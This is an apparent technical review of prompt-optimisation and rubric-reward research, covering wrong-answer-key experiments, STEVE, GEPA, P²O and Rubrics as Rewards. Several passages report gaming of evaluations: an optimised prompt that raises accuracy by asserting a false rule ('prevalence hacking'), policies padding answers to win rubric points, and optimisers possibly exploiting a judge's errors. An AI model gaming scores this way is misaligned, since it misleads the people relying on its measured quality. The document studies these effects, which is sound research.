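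In another test, the team optimised prompts for 100 steps on the same 30 questions. A neural network trained this way would start to memorise the questions, and its training score would climb while its test score stalled or fell. But the prompts' training score was about the same after ten passes as after one. With the wrong key, the prompts never came to produce the wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, that key always gave the option after the right one, a rule that one sentence in the prompt could have stated.

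### A false criticism that raised the score

The evaluations in these experiments came from a template that set Claude's answer beside the key. In a further variant, closer to an LLM judge, a critic model wrote the evaluation without seeing the key, which the team used only to improve the critic's prompt. Wrong keys again caused no significant loss. On Web of Lies, without validation, a critic that graded from 0 to 100 produced worse prompts than the template did (p = 0.0010). With validation, the critic's prompts may have been better than the template's, but the evidence fell just short of the significance threshold.

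Melcer and colleagues examined why one of these validated prompts had done unusually well. The prompt was about a hundred lines long and had eight parts. They tested it with each part removed and with each part alone, and found that the third part was responsible. In it, Claude had written that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", and that being tempted to answer "unknown" is a sign to dig deeper. The first claim is false, because some of the puzzles have no definitive answer.

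The team traced the instruction to a puzzle about Raymond, Murphy and Sima. Claude had answered "unknown" for all three. The critic scored this zero and asserted that all three tell the truth, although one person's status is impossible to determine. The next request turned this into general advice not to give up, on the grounds that such puzzles have definite answers. The one after that turned the advice into criticism of the prompt, and the final rewrite turned the criticism into an instruction. Accuracy rose because Claude answers "unknown" too often and is usually wrong when it does.

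The team calls this prevalence hacking, because the prompt scores better on the common answers at the expense of the rare one. Feedback based on the real answer key usually led to milder advice, such as trying several approaches before answering "unknown". That advice was more accurate, but Claude often gave up early anyway and scored lower.

This is one prompt, picked because it did well, but it illustrates the team's general explanation. They think optimisation mostly finds the right format and some general instructions, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers within the length limit, and rarely learns anything specific from a single question. If so, a wrong answer key would do little harm.

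Two later papers fit this reading. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined 2,095 successive rewrites by DSPy and tested 60 combinations of edit type and task type. Two associations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both on tasks that require a sequence of operations. Adding redundant text was associated with a loss of about 6 percentage points, and adding instructions for the model to monitor its own reasoning with a gain of about 6. These are general features of a prompt. The edits may not have caused the changes, however, because optimisers choose edits in response to earlier results. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no significant gains from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models. It argues that better prompts can fix how a model approaches a task but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

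### What the test could have missed

A non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. Melcer and colleagues calculated the power of their comparisons, which is the chance of detecting a real effect, for a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. For wrong keys, each comparison without validation had a reasonable power of 0.79. Each comparison with validation had a power of only 0.12, so it would have missed even a large loss 88% of the time. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from the runs without validation, whereas ProTeGi and TextGrad both select prompts by score. Smaller losses could have gone undetected in either setting.

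The experiment also changed the answer key, not the feedback itself. Claude wrote its advice after reading the question, the attempt and the wrong key, so the advice may still have been sensible. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) reports a similar effect when up to 60% of the outside evaluations were flipped. Comments on individual turns, which did not depend on those evaluations, partly made up for the errors. Giving the optimiser criticism written for a different task would test whether the words matter, but Melcer and colleagues did not try this.

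All three tasks also have fixed answers. The answer key to a multiple-choice question gives the optimiser only a letter, which is little help with the next question. A judge's remark that an answer "gives no dose" is easier to apply to other questions, so misleading remarks of that kind might do more damage. The team also tested only one model. They note that earlier work with older models found gains over many steps, whereas Claude wrote a fairly complete prompt on the first step.

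In a different setting, the content of the feedback mattered a lot. *MoMHa* (2026) optimised the whole harness around a model, meaning the prompts and code that call it. On a synthetic text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% when the optimiser was given only scores and 57.0% when it was given full records of the attempts. Adding a written summary to the scores lowered the best accuracy to 34.9%. The paper suggests that summaries hide which call in a chain went wrong. A judge's justification is also a kind of summary, so it may be safer to pass on the graded answer with it.

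### Choosing which errors to learn from

*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the textual gradient but changes which attempts the optimiser learns from. In its opening example, a prompt starts with 74.1% accuracy. One update based on a question the model failed raises this to 88.9%, while an update based on a question it answered correctly lowers it to 38.5%. Xu and colleagues suspect that a model asked to criticise a good answer gives little useful feedback, so the resulting edit is close to random.

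Learning only from failures caused a different problem. In the same example, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 73.2% after 12 steps, as special rules lengthened the prompt to more than 1,000 tokens. Melcer and colleagues saw no such decline in 100 steps, but their optimiser was given successes as well as failures. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably handles a cluttered prompt better than the GPT-3.5 model used in most of Xu and colleagues' experiments.

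STEVE therefore adds a check. At each step it takes four questions that the current prompt gets wrong, writes criticism from them and generates three candidate prompts. It also draws 20 questions from those that the original prompt got right, and scores each candidate as follows:

score = improvement on the four hard questions − λ × loss on the 20 others

A candidate needs a score above zero to replace the current prompt. The penalty weight λ starts at 1.5 and grows by 0.1 per step. At the start, a candidate that fixes one of the four hard questions gains 0.25. If it breaks three of the other 20, the penalty is 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225, so it can still pass. If it breaks four, the penalty is 0.30 and STEVE rejects it.

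To see what each part contributed, Xu and colleagues compared partial versions on three tasks (accuracy in %):

| Version | School mathematics | Commonsense questions | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Feedback on correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Feedback on all answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Feedback on errors only, no check | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
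| Feedback on errors only, with the check | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Feedback on correct answers was useless here, though far less destructive than in the opening example. The table suggests that the source of the criticism matters, which the wrong-key experiments did not test, but it doesn't show that the criticism has to be accurate. Melcer and colleagues propose that an error may help mainly by revealing that the prompt lacks some general instruction. The last row's advantage over the one above it comes from selection by score, not from better feedback.

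Across ten benchmarks and three feedback models, STEVE scored on average more than 15 points above the starting prompt and 3.5 points above the strongest competing method. TextGrad ended below the starting prompt in 5 of those 30 settings. With newer models (GPT-5.4-mini answering, GPT-5.4 writing the feedback), STEVE reached 52% on a harder counting task, compared with 44% for TextGrad and 18% for the starting prompt. On school mathematics and programming, STEVE scored higher than TextGrad by half a point or less.

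In *Modular Prompt Optimization*, Sharma and Henley (2026) divided prompts into five fixed sections (role, context, task details, constraints and output format) to try to keep them from becoming muddled. A critic model proposes improvements to each section separately, and another model call removes repetition. On two sets of multiple-choice questions with two small open models, this method beat an untuned prompt with the same sections by 1.7 to 4.3 points. TextGrad did slightly worse than the untuned prompt in three of the four cases. With 1,172 and 1,400 test questions, the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

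According to Sharma and Henley's formula, their critic reads the section and the rest of the prompt, but not the model's answers. Their "textual gradient" is therefore closer to the blind improvement that Melcer and colleagues used for comparison than to feedback on errors. Its success is further evidence that a prompt can improve without diagnosing what went wrong. *TextualVerifier* (2025) instead tries to make the diagnosis more reliable by having a model check the reasoning step by step and take a majority vote. This raised TextGrad's accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% but required about six extra calls.

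### Searching without any criticism

If criticism mostly serves to produce varied candidates, generating more of them should also help. Melcer and colleagues found some support for this in a follow-up experiment that used the critic on Web of Lies. Choosing from five candidates at each step beat having no validation (p = 0.0014), but testing a single candidate before accepting it did not do so significantly (p = 0.44). Validation seems to have helped by giving the optimiser more chances to find a good prompt, rather than by blocking bad ones.

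Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, removed criticism, so no model reads a failed attempt. A model sees a few random training examples and proposes a prompt. The program scores the prompt on validation questions and keeps it if it beats the best so far. With GPT-4.1-mini on six benchmarks, this method matched the average accuracy of GEPA, which relies on reflection, with 55% fewer rollouts.

The two methods tied on average but differed by task. Chen's simple search did better at following precise instructions, while GEPA led on mathematics and, by 6 points, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Reading failed attempts may therefore help mainly on tasks that require harder reasoning. However, the GPT-4.1-mini average comes from a single random seed, and the two methods had different budgets.

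## GEPA: evolving prompts from written feedback

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Chen's simple search matched on average, combines written feedback with a search that maintains several prompts at once. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *GEPA* that the method could beat reinforcement learning with far fewer attempts at each task. Their experiments leave little doubt that the whole procedure can work, but they show less clearly how much the written feedback contributes.

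### One round of the search

GEPA can improve a system that calls a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. The developer supplies the starting prompts, some example tasks and a feedback function. Given an answer, this function returns a score and a piece of text, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the criteria that the answer failed. GEPA sets part of the tasks aside for validation and scores the starting system on them. It then repeats six steps:

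1. Pick a version of the system from the pool of versions found so far. At first, the pool holds only the starting system.
2. Run this version on a batch of three training tasks.
3. Collect the score and the feedback text for each answer, along with the model's intermediate steps.
4. Give all of this to a reflecting model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites one of the prompts. GEPA takes the system's prompts in turn.
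5. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher.
6. Score a version that passes on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average validation score. The reflecting model never reads the validation tasks, so they influence the result only through scores. Validation also uses most of the rollouts.

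GEPA instructs the reflecting model to record niche facts about the task and any strategy that might work again. The resulting prompts are often long lists of rules, some very specific.

Testing a new prompt on three tasks is a weak way to tell whether it is an improvement. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 458 revisions that had passed this test in runs of GEPA and several modified versions. On the full validation set, 233 of them (51%) beat the prompt they came from, and 171 did worse. For standard GEPA, 85 out of 150 (57%) did better. The test may still filter out the worst revisions, which the paper can't rule out because it did not examine the ones that failed. But much of the selection happens later, on the validation tasks.

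### Choosing which prompt to revise

The obvious rule for step 1 is to revise the prompt with the best average score. Agrawal and colleagues found that this often traps the search, which spends its budget on refining one good prompt without success. GEPA instead looks at the validation tasks one by one. Suppose the medical chatbot has three prompts, and the developer has three validation questions:

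| Prompt | Fever | Rash | Head injury | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

GEPA first finds the prompts with the top score on each question. Prompt A leads on fever, A and C tie on the rash, and B leads on the head injury. GEPA then drops C, because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. A and B form the Pareto front, because each beats the other on at least one question. GEPA picks one of them at random to revise, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which it has the top score, so it revises A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time.

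GEPA keeps prompt B instead of C, even though C has a higher average. A does well on everything that C does well on, but B may contain an instruction about head injuries that the other prompts lack. A later revision of B could keep that instruction and fix the rest.

GEPA also has an option called Merge, which combines two versions of the system that share an ancestor but have since had different prompts revised. The merged version keeps the revised prompts from both.

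### A privacy prompt from first version to last

PUPA is a collection of real user requests that contain private information. A trusted model rewrites each request so that a stronger outside model can help without learning who the user is. The trusted model then turns the outside model's reply into an answer. An LLM judge grades the answer's quality and how much private information leaked, and the score combines the two grades.

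Agrawal and colleagues published the prompts from one run with GPT-4.1 Mini. The validation scores are out of 100.

| Version | Score | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 82.26 | Asks for a request that protects the user's privacy, in two sentences |
| Candidate 2 | 90.99 | Replace names, dates, places and links with general terms; keep the purpose of the request; explain the changes |
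| Candidate 4 | 94.44 | Summarise the user's own texts instead of passing them on; say when a character profile is fictional |
| Candidate 5 | 94.67 | Disguise client names and details of contracts; replace exact dates with approximate ones |

Candidate 11, the best prompt of the run, adds rules for internal system names, subscription types and technical jargon. On the 221 test requests, GEPA raised this model's score from 78.57 to 94.47.

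The first rewrite produced about 70% of the gain up to candidate 5. Its rules are sensible but general, and someone who knew the task's purpose could have written most of them without seeing any graded requests. Some later additions clearly come from individual requests. Candidate 4, for example, includes advice to write "an interdisciplinary health minor" in place of a particular course code. Candidate 11 includes what looks like a person's full name as an example of something to remove. Only the trusted model reads this prompt, but a developer who shared it would also be sharing a name from the training data.

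The judge's contribution to these rewrites is limited. According to the paper's appendix, the feedback text on PUPA only splits the score into its two parts, quality and leakage. The reflecting model received no justification from the judge, so it could see that a rewritten request had leaked something but had to compare the request with the original to find the leak.

### Where the other tasks get their feedback

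The remaining five tasks do not use a judge's reasons either:

| Task | What the system does | Feedback text |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answers questions that require several Wikipedia articles | The relevant articles it has yet to find at each stage |
| HoVer | Finds the articles needed to check a claim | The correct articles it found and those it missed |
| IFBench | Follows precise instructions about the form of an answer | The instructions it followed and those it broke |
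| AIME-2025 | Solves competition mathematics problems | None described |
| LiveBench-Math | Solves mathematics problems | None described |

The feedback on the first two tasks comes from an answer key, and a program can check whether a response follows the instructions in IFBench. Feedback from these sources is short, correct and tied to the task. An LLM judge's justification may be longer, but it can also be wrong or have little to do with the verdict. GEPA's results on these tasks therefore don't show how well the method would work with a judge's written reasons.

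HotpotQA best illustrates what informative feedback can add. The starting prompt for the second search was a single line naming the input and output. GEPA's version includes the advice that the missing article is often about something broader than the first one. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question concerns the whole region, the model should search for the region. The reflecting model could hardly have inferred this from a low score alone, although it might have worked it out from the question and the search results.

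### Against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO and with MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser. MIPROv2 proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples for each prompt, then uses scores to search for the best combination. It does not read criticism of failed answers. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

| Task | Starting prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA+Merge |
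|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 52.40 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. In the 2026 conference version, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 19, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The search continued to 3,593 rollouts because a developer can't know at that point that no better prompt will turn up. Over complete runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times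 fewer rollouts than GRPO.

GEPA's lead over GRPO is also very uneven. HotpotQA and HoVer account for 93% of it, and on the other four tasks GEPA is ahead by an average of only 0.65 points. GRPO wins on AIME-2025 by 38 to 32, a difference of nine correct attempts out of 150 (30 problems with five attempts each). On IFBench, which tests kinds of instructions that do not occur in training, GEPA+Merge scores almost 9 points below the starting prompts. With GPT-4.1 Mini, however, it gets the best IFBench score of any method. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the low score came from merging at the wrong time for the smaller model.

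Each task had only 45 to 150 training examples, very few for reinforcement learning. In the main comparison, GRPO trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole model. GRPO trailed GEPA by a similar margin when it trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer, so LoRA is probably not the main reason for its weak results there. The experiments support the claim that rewriting a bare starting prompt can beat this amount of reinforcement learning on a small set of tasks. They don't show that rewriting would still do better with thousands of training examples.

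### The text or the search?

In their published ablation (an experiment that swaps one part of a method), Agrawal and colleagues varied how GEPA chooses the prompt to revise. All three variants receive the same feedback, so the ablation doesn't test GEPA without the feedback text. That would be the natural test after the wrong-answer-key results of Melcer and colleagues. The scores are averages over four tasks for Qwen3 8B, starting from 48.84.

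| Rule for choosing the next prompt to revise | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always the one with the best average | 54.89 | +6.05 |
| From the best four | 53.95 | +5.11 |
| From the Pareto front | 61.28 | +12.44 |

The choice of rule doubled the gain when the feedback was identical. The results for TextGrad are similar. The team gave TextGrad the same feedback as GEPA, except for comments on individual prompts within a system, which TextGrad can't use. Across all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.19 points, compared with 6.11 for TextGrad.

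A Pareto front may not be the only way to get this benefit. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) keeps a single best prompt, but shows the reflecting model the feedback from all earlier comparisons. On the same four tasks, it averaged 62.4 to GEPA's 61.3 with Qwen3 8B, and 66.6 to GEPA's 67.0 with GPT-4.1 Mini. The two methods differed more on individual tasks. With GPT-4.1 Mini, Feedback Descent was 6 points ahead on HoVer and almost 9 behind on PUPA.

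MIPROv2 gives a rough idea of how much scores alone can improve prompts. With Qwen3 8B, it gained 13 points on HotpotQA and 12 on HoVer, while GEPA gained 20 and 17. On PUPA with GPT-4.1 Mini, a version of MIPROv2 that changed only the instructions scored 91.85, compared with 94.47 for GEPA. But the two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute these gaps to the written feedback.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, came closer to running the missing experiment. They built a search like GEPA's and varied which attempts the reflecting model could read. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, both answered the questions and rewrote the prompts. In all rows below the first, the search used the same check on three tasks before validation.

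| What the reflecting model read | LiveBench-Math | Average of four other tasks | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt, no optimisation | 34.0 | 48.9 | 45.9 |
| Failed attempts | 67.7 | 50.4 | 53.9 |
| A balanced mix of failures and successes | 62.2 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| Random attempts | 47.3 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| No attempts | 46.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |

Reading failures helped a lot on LiveBench-Math. On the other four tasks, a model that rewrote the prompt without reading any attempts did slightly better on average than one that read failures. Without the check on three tasks, this blind rewriting averaged only 47.3, so its success depended heavily on selection by score. Each figure comes from a single search, and differences of a point or two are probably noise. Another variant replaced test scores with an LLM judge that read the new prompts and chose the most promising one. It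 averaged 48.1, and on three of the five tasks the search ended with the starting prompt.

Even this experiment removed the attempts along with the feedback on them, so it did not test whether adding a written comment helps when the reflecting model sees the same attempts and scores. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) makes such a comparison for training weights and finds that a judge's critique works better than a sentence stating only whether the answer was right. That result may not carry over to prompts, because the reflecting model can often work out the criticism for itself.

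Written feedback should matter most when it contains information the reflecting model can't work out itself. In a side experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote code for an unfamiliar AMD chip, and the feedback function used compiler errors to look up relevant passages in technical manuals. GEPA raised the code's average use of the chip's vector units from 4.25% to 30.52%. Giving the model the manuals directly and tuning its prompt with MIPROv2 reached 19.03%. GEPA was free to overfit because the aim was to solve these particular tasks.

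### Gains that reach new tasks, and gains that don't

Independent tests have since found large improvements in some cases and none in others. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) used GEPA to help models recognise whether a medical note contains an error. The feedback included the faulty sentence and its correction from human labels. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, and Qwen3-32B's from 57.8% to 69.0%. Two doctors had scored 79.6% and 71.6% on the same benchmark. The training notes came from exam questions, but GPT-5 improved even more on real hospital notes, from 57.6% to 72.9%. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did not improve, and their accuracy stayed close to chance.

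In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (October 2026), Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues tested GEPA on two reasoning models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reflecting model. A program did all the scoring.

| Model and task | Starting prompt | GEPA | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, mathematics | 85.2 | 90.8 | 0.0047 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, mathematics | 82.8 | 90.4 | 0.0002 |
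| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | 81.5 | 80.9 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 82.2 | 1.00 |

On HotpotQA with Qwen, GEPA found nothing better than the starting prompt and returned it unchanged. This is consistent with the earlier gain of 20 points, because the task was easier here and left less for a prompt to fix. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the relevant paragraphs along with some irrelevant ones, whereas the system Agrawal and colleagues used had to write its own search queries.

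With DeepSeek on HotpotQA, GEPA's chosen prompt had gained 1.3 points on the validation tasks before losing 0.8 on the test, using a combined score for accuracy, format and reliability. Giummarra and colleagues estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce when a search keeps the best of several prompts that are no better than the original:

lucky gain ≈ (σ ÷ √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

Here *n* is the number of validation tasks, *k* is the number of prompts tried on them, and σ is the standard deviation of the change in score from task to task. In this run, *n* was 100, *k* was 9 and σ was 0.181. The formula gives 0.0181 × 2.10, or about 3.8 points, so a gain of 1.3 was weak evidence of a real improvement. On mathematics, the same model gained 6.0 points in validation, compared with 3.4 expected from luck, and the improvement carried over to the test. The formula is only a rule of thumb, because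 it treats the prompts as independent when each one is derived from another.

The mathematics prompt for DeepSeek mostly changed how the model presented its answers. Its instructions were to output only the final answer in a box, give exact values instead of decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in a particular form. Giummarra and colleagues attribute the model's gain mainly to the scoring program being able to read and match its answers. The gain is useful to someone who needs answers in this format, but it doesn't mean the model became better at mathematics.

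*AdaGEPA* changes one of the three tasks in each batch to make better use of the feedback. It looks up where the current prompt has scored badly and, if possible, swaps in a task that tests this weakness. On PUPA, this raised the average validation score over five runs from 84.64 to 85.90. Another test involves tracking what a customer wants during a dialogue. With half the rollouts, AdaGEPA's prompts got a share of the new dialogues fully right that was 7.7 percentage points higher than standard GEPA's with the full budget. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten new pairs of runs, AdaGEPA was again ahead at the halfway point, but the two methods finished level on the validation dialogues. Choosing the tasks seems to speed up the search more than it improves the final prompt.

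### Using evolved prompts to train the model

GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt at it fails. *P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses GEPA to address this. After each pass through the training problems, GEPA evolves prompts that help with the ones the policy solved at most once in six attempts. On the next pass, the policy attempts these hard problems with the new prompts, but the training update treats the answers as if the policy had written them without the extra instructions. The trained model should then be able to solve such problems without a special prompt.

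Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Its average score was 45.9% before training and 54.9% after reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO. It reached 63.0% with P²O, which combines reinforcement learning with prompt optimization and used the same number of rollouts as GRPO.

The difficult part was transferring the gain from the prompt to the weights. On a second set of 5,000 problems, P²O reached 65.2% without its usual filter on unusual words. When the update kept the evolved prompt in the input instead of removing it, the result fell to 55.6%, below the 60.5% for GRPO alone. The policy had apparently learned to solve the problems only when given the prompt.

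A higher-scoring prompt also didn't always produce a better model. Lu and colleagues compared two reflecting models, the original Qwen3-4B and the much stronger Kimi-K2, on the first set of problems, again without the filter. After the first pass, the policy solved an average of 24.4% of a sample of hard problems with Kimi's prompts and 16.2% with Qwen's. But the model trained with Kimi's prompts finished at 57.9%, compared with 64.2% for the one trained with Qwen's.

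Lu and colleagues suggest that Kimi's prompts led to reasoning too far from what the small model would write unaided, so the small model learned less from it. They did not test this explanation directly, and the result reversed on the second set of problems, where Kimi's prompts led to the better model with the same settings (65.2% versus 62.4%). With the filter on, Qwen's prompts led to the better model on both sets, but by less than a percentage point on the second.

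### A grocery assistant tuned with a rubric judge

*Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) applies GEPA to a task with no answer key. Its shopping assistant, built for the delivery company DoorDash, uses several cooperating agents to turn requests such as "my usuals" into a full cart. For each conversation, an LLM judge decides which of 14 yes-or-no checks apply, then grades the conversation on those. The checks cover shopping, personalisation, conversation and safety.

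The team began by using GEPA to improve the judge's prompt, with human grades as the standard. The new prompt specifies, for example, that a whole cake and a slice are different products, and that an item in the search results doesn't count as being in the cart. Overall agreement with the human graders rose from 84.1% to 91.4% according to the paper's text, or from 88.5% to 93.5% according to its weighted average. On personalisation, the judge still disagreed with the human graders on about one verdict in five.

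The team then used the judge's verdicts to optimise the assistant. In the published prompt for the shopping checks, the judge returns verdicts without justifications, so the optimiser is given which check failed but has to infer why from the conversation. They first ran GEPA on each agent separately, using a small rubric for each. They also tried a version called MAMUT, which revises all the agents' prompts together and scores whole conversations. Changing a prompt changes the conversation, so a simulator supplies the customer's messages. It replays the real customer's next message if the assistant's action means the same thing as in the original conversation, and otherwise has a model write a new one.

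On 238 held-out conversations, the weighted pass rate was 77.1% with separately tuned agents and 84.7% with MAMUT. Safety improved most, from 76% to 88%. Herrera and colleagues explain that an agent can pass all its own checks even when the coordinating agent fails to pass on a customer's preferences, a fault that shows up only in the whole conversation. One separately tuned agent, which searches for products that match those preferences, improved during optimisation but not on the test.

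The comparison has no result for the assistant's original prompts, so it shows that MAMUT did better than tuning the agents one by one, but not how much either method improved the assistant. The same judge also guided the search and graded the final conversations. If the judge consistently makes a mistake, such as accepting a substitute that customers would send back, MAMUT could have found prompts that exploit it, and the pass rate would still have risen. New human grades for the final conversations would have helped to rule this out.

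## Rubrics as Rewards: training a model on rubric scores

GEPA improves a prompt without changing the model's weights. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI instead trained a model's weights with reinforcement learning, using a judge's rubric scores as the reward but not the judge's reasons. They published their method, Rubrics as Rewards, in July 2025 and presented a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2026.

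### Writing a rubric for every question

The team collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions from public datasets, each with a reference answer. Before training, OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o generated a rubric for each question from the question and its reference answer. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria, and the rubrics averaged 7.5. Each criterion had to contain everything needed to check it. For example, a judge model might be unable to pick the best scan for finding a stone in the ureter, but it can check whether the answer names a non-contrast helical CT scan.

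The rubric writer also put each criterion in one of four categories. In the weighted sum, essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.8.

During training, the policy receives only the question. It writes 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scores them using the rubric, and GRPO updates the policy from the scores. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model not yet trained to follow instructions.

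Partial credit suits GRPO, which learns nothing from a question when every answer gets the same score. Suppose the reward is simply pass or fail, and each of *G* answers passes with probability *p*. Then:

chance of no learning signal = *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

For a hard question with *p* = 0.1 and eight answers, this is 0.43. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference while training a small model to rewrite search queries. Scores within a group differed in 6.5% of groups under a pass-or-fail reward, and in 44% under a graded reward that combined a rubric with a measure of search success. But variation helps only if it reflects quality, since a judge that added random errors would also make the scores vary.

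### One verdict at a time, or one score for the whole list

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those verdicts. With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria per question, that takes about 120 verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. In their published prompt, they ask only for the score, not for a reason.

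The first version of the paper reports these results, in percent. The HealthBench scores cover 1,000 of the benchmark's conversations, with GPT-4o-mini checking the answers against the physicians' criteria. The policies in the GPQA-Diamond column were trained on the science questions.

| Reward during training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No training (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8.18 | 30.30 |
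| No training (the developer's instruction-tuned version) | 23.59 | 35.98 |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 24.89 | 34.09 |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with the reference answer to compare | 31.55 | 37.75 |
| General criteria, the same for every question | 24.72 | 34.85 |
| Explicit aggregation, o3-mini rubrics | 25.59 | 33.33 |
| Explicit aggregation, GPT-4o rubrics | 29.79 | 30.30 |
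| Implicit aggregation, o3-mini rubrics | 31.07 | 38.64 |
| Implicit aggregation, GPT-4o rubrics | 31.94 | 36.62 |

On HealthBench, the best rubric method scored 7 points higher than training on scores from a judge without a rubric, a relative gain of 28%. In the conference version, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over the same kind of baseline. With a baseline score near 34, a 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond is about 2.4 points, or about five of its 198 questions.

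Implicit aggregation did better than explicit aggregation with both sets of rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues explain that a judge can weigh the criteria differently for each question, whereas the formula uses fixed weights. For the parent whose two-year-old has a fever, a rubric might make naming the warning signs essential, giving the dose important and using plain language optional, with recommending aspirin as the pitfall. An answer that omits the warning signs but meets the other three criteria scores 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or 0.64, under the formula. A judge that reads the whole list can give the same answer a 2 because the omission ruins it.

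The choice of weights doesn't seem to be the main problem, though. In a smaller experiment with implicit aggregation, the policy scored 37.2 on HealthBench with full rubrics and 37.6 without the weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed while changing how they were weighted and combined, and also found no consistent improvement in the resulting evaluations.

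There are also theoretical reasons to prefer separate verdicts. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel out in the sum. With an error variance of τ² on each criterion, the variance of the reward is:

τ² × (sum of the squared weights) ÷ (sum of the weights)²

With the fever weights this is 0.28 τ², so the total is much less noisy than a single verdict. Errors in the same direction, such as those from a preference for long answers, don't cancel. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that an overall comparison of two answers gives little information about any one criterion, because the other criteria obscure its effect. With eight equal criteria, it gives on the order of 1/64 as much information as a comparison on that criterion alone. This matters less when a formula then adds the criterion scores together.

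The Korean company NAVER found that the practical difference between the two rules was answer length. Its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares them for a medical model on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and on the companion test HealthBench Professional. The adjusted scores penalise long answers.

| Aggregation | Hard | Hard, adjusted for length | Professional | Professional, adjusted for length |
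|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| Implicit | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

Explicit aggregation gives better ordinary scores, but its adjusted scores drop sharply, so NAVER chose implicit aggregation. The drop is probably because a policy can earn more separate points by writing more, while a judge scoring the whole answer may mark it down for padding that no criterion forbids. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supports this explanation. Training on a weighted sum made medical answers less appropriate by criteria held out from training, a form of reward hacking that the next section covers. Having the judge score the same criteria as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the loss.

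### What the reference answer adds

In the main results, a judge with the reference answer but no rubric did almost as well on HealthBench as the best rubric method (31.55 versus 31.94). Much of the benefit could therefore come from the reference answer, and the rubric might only convey its content to the judge. To test this, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and evaluated it on others.

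| Reward during training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9 |
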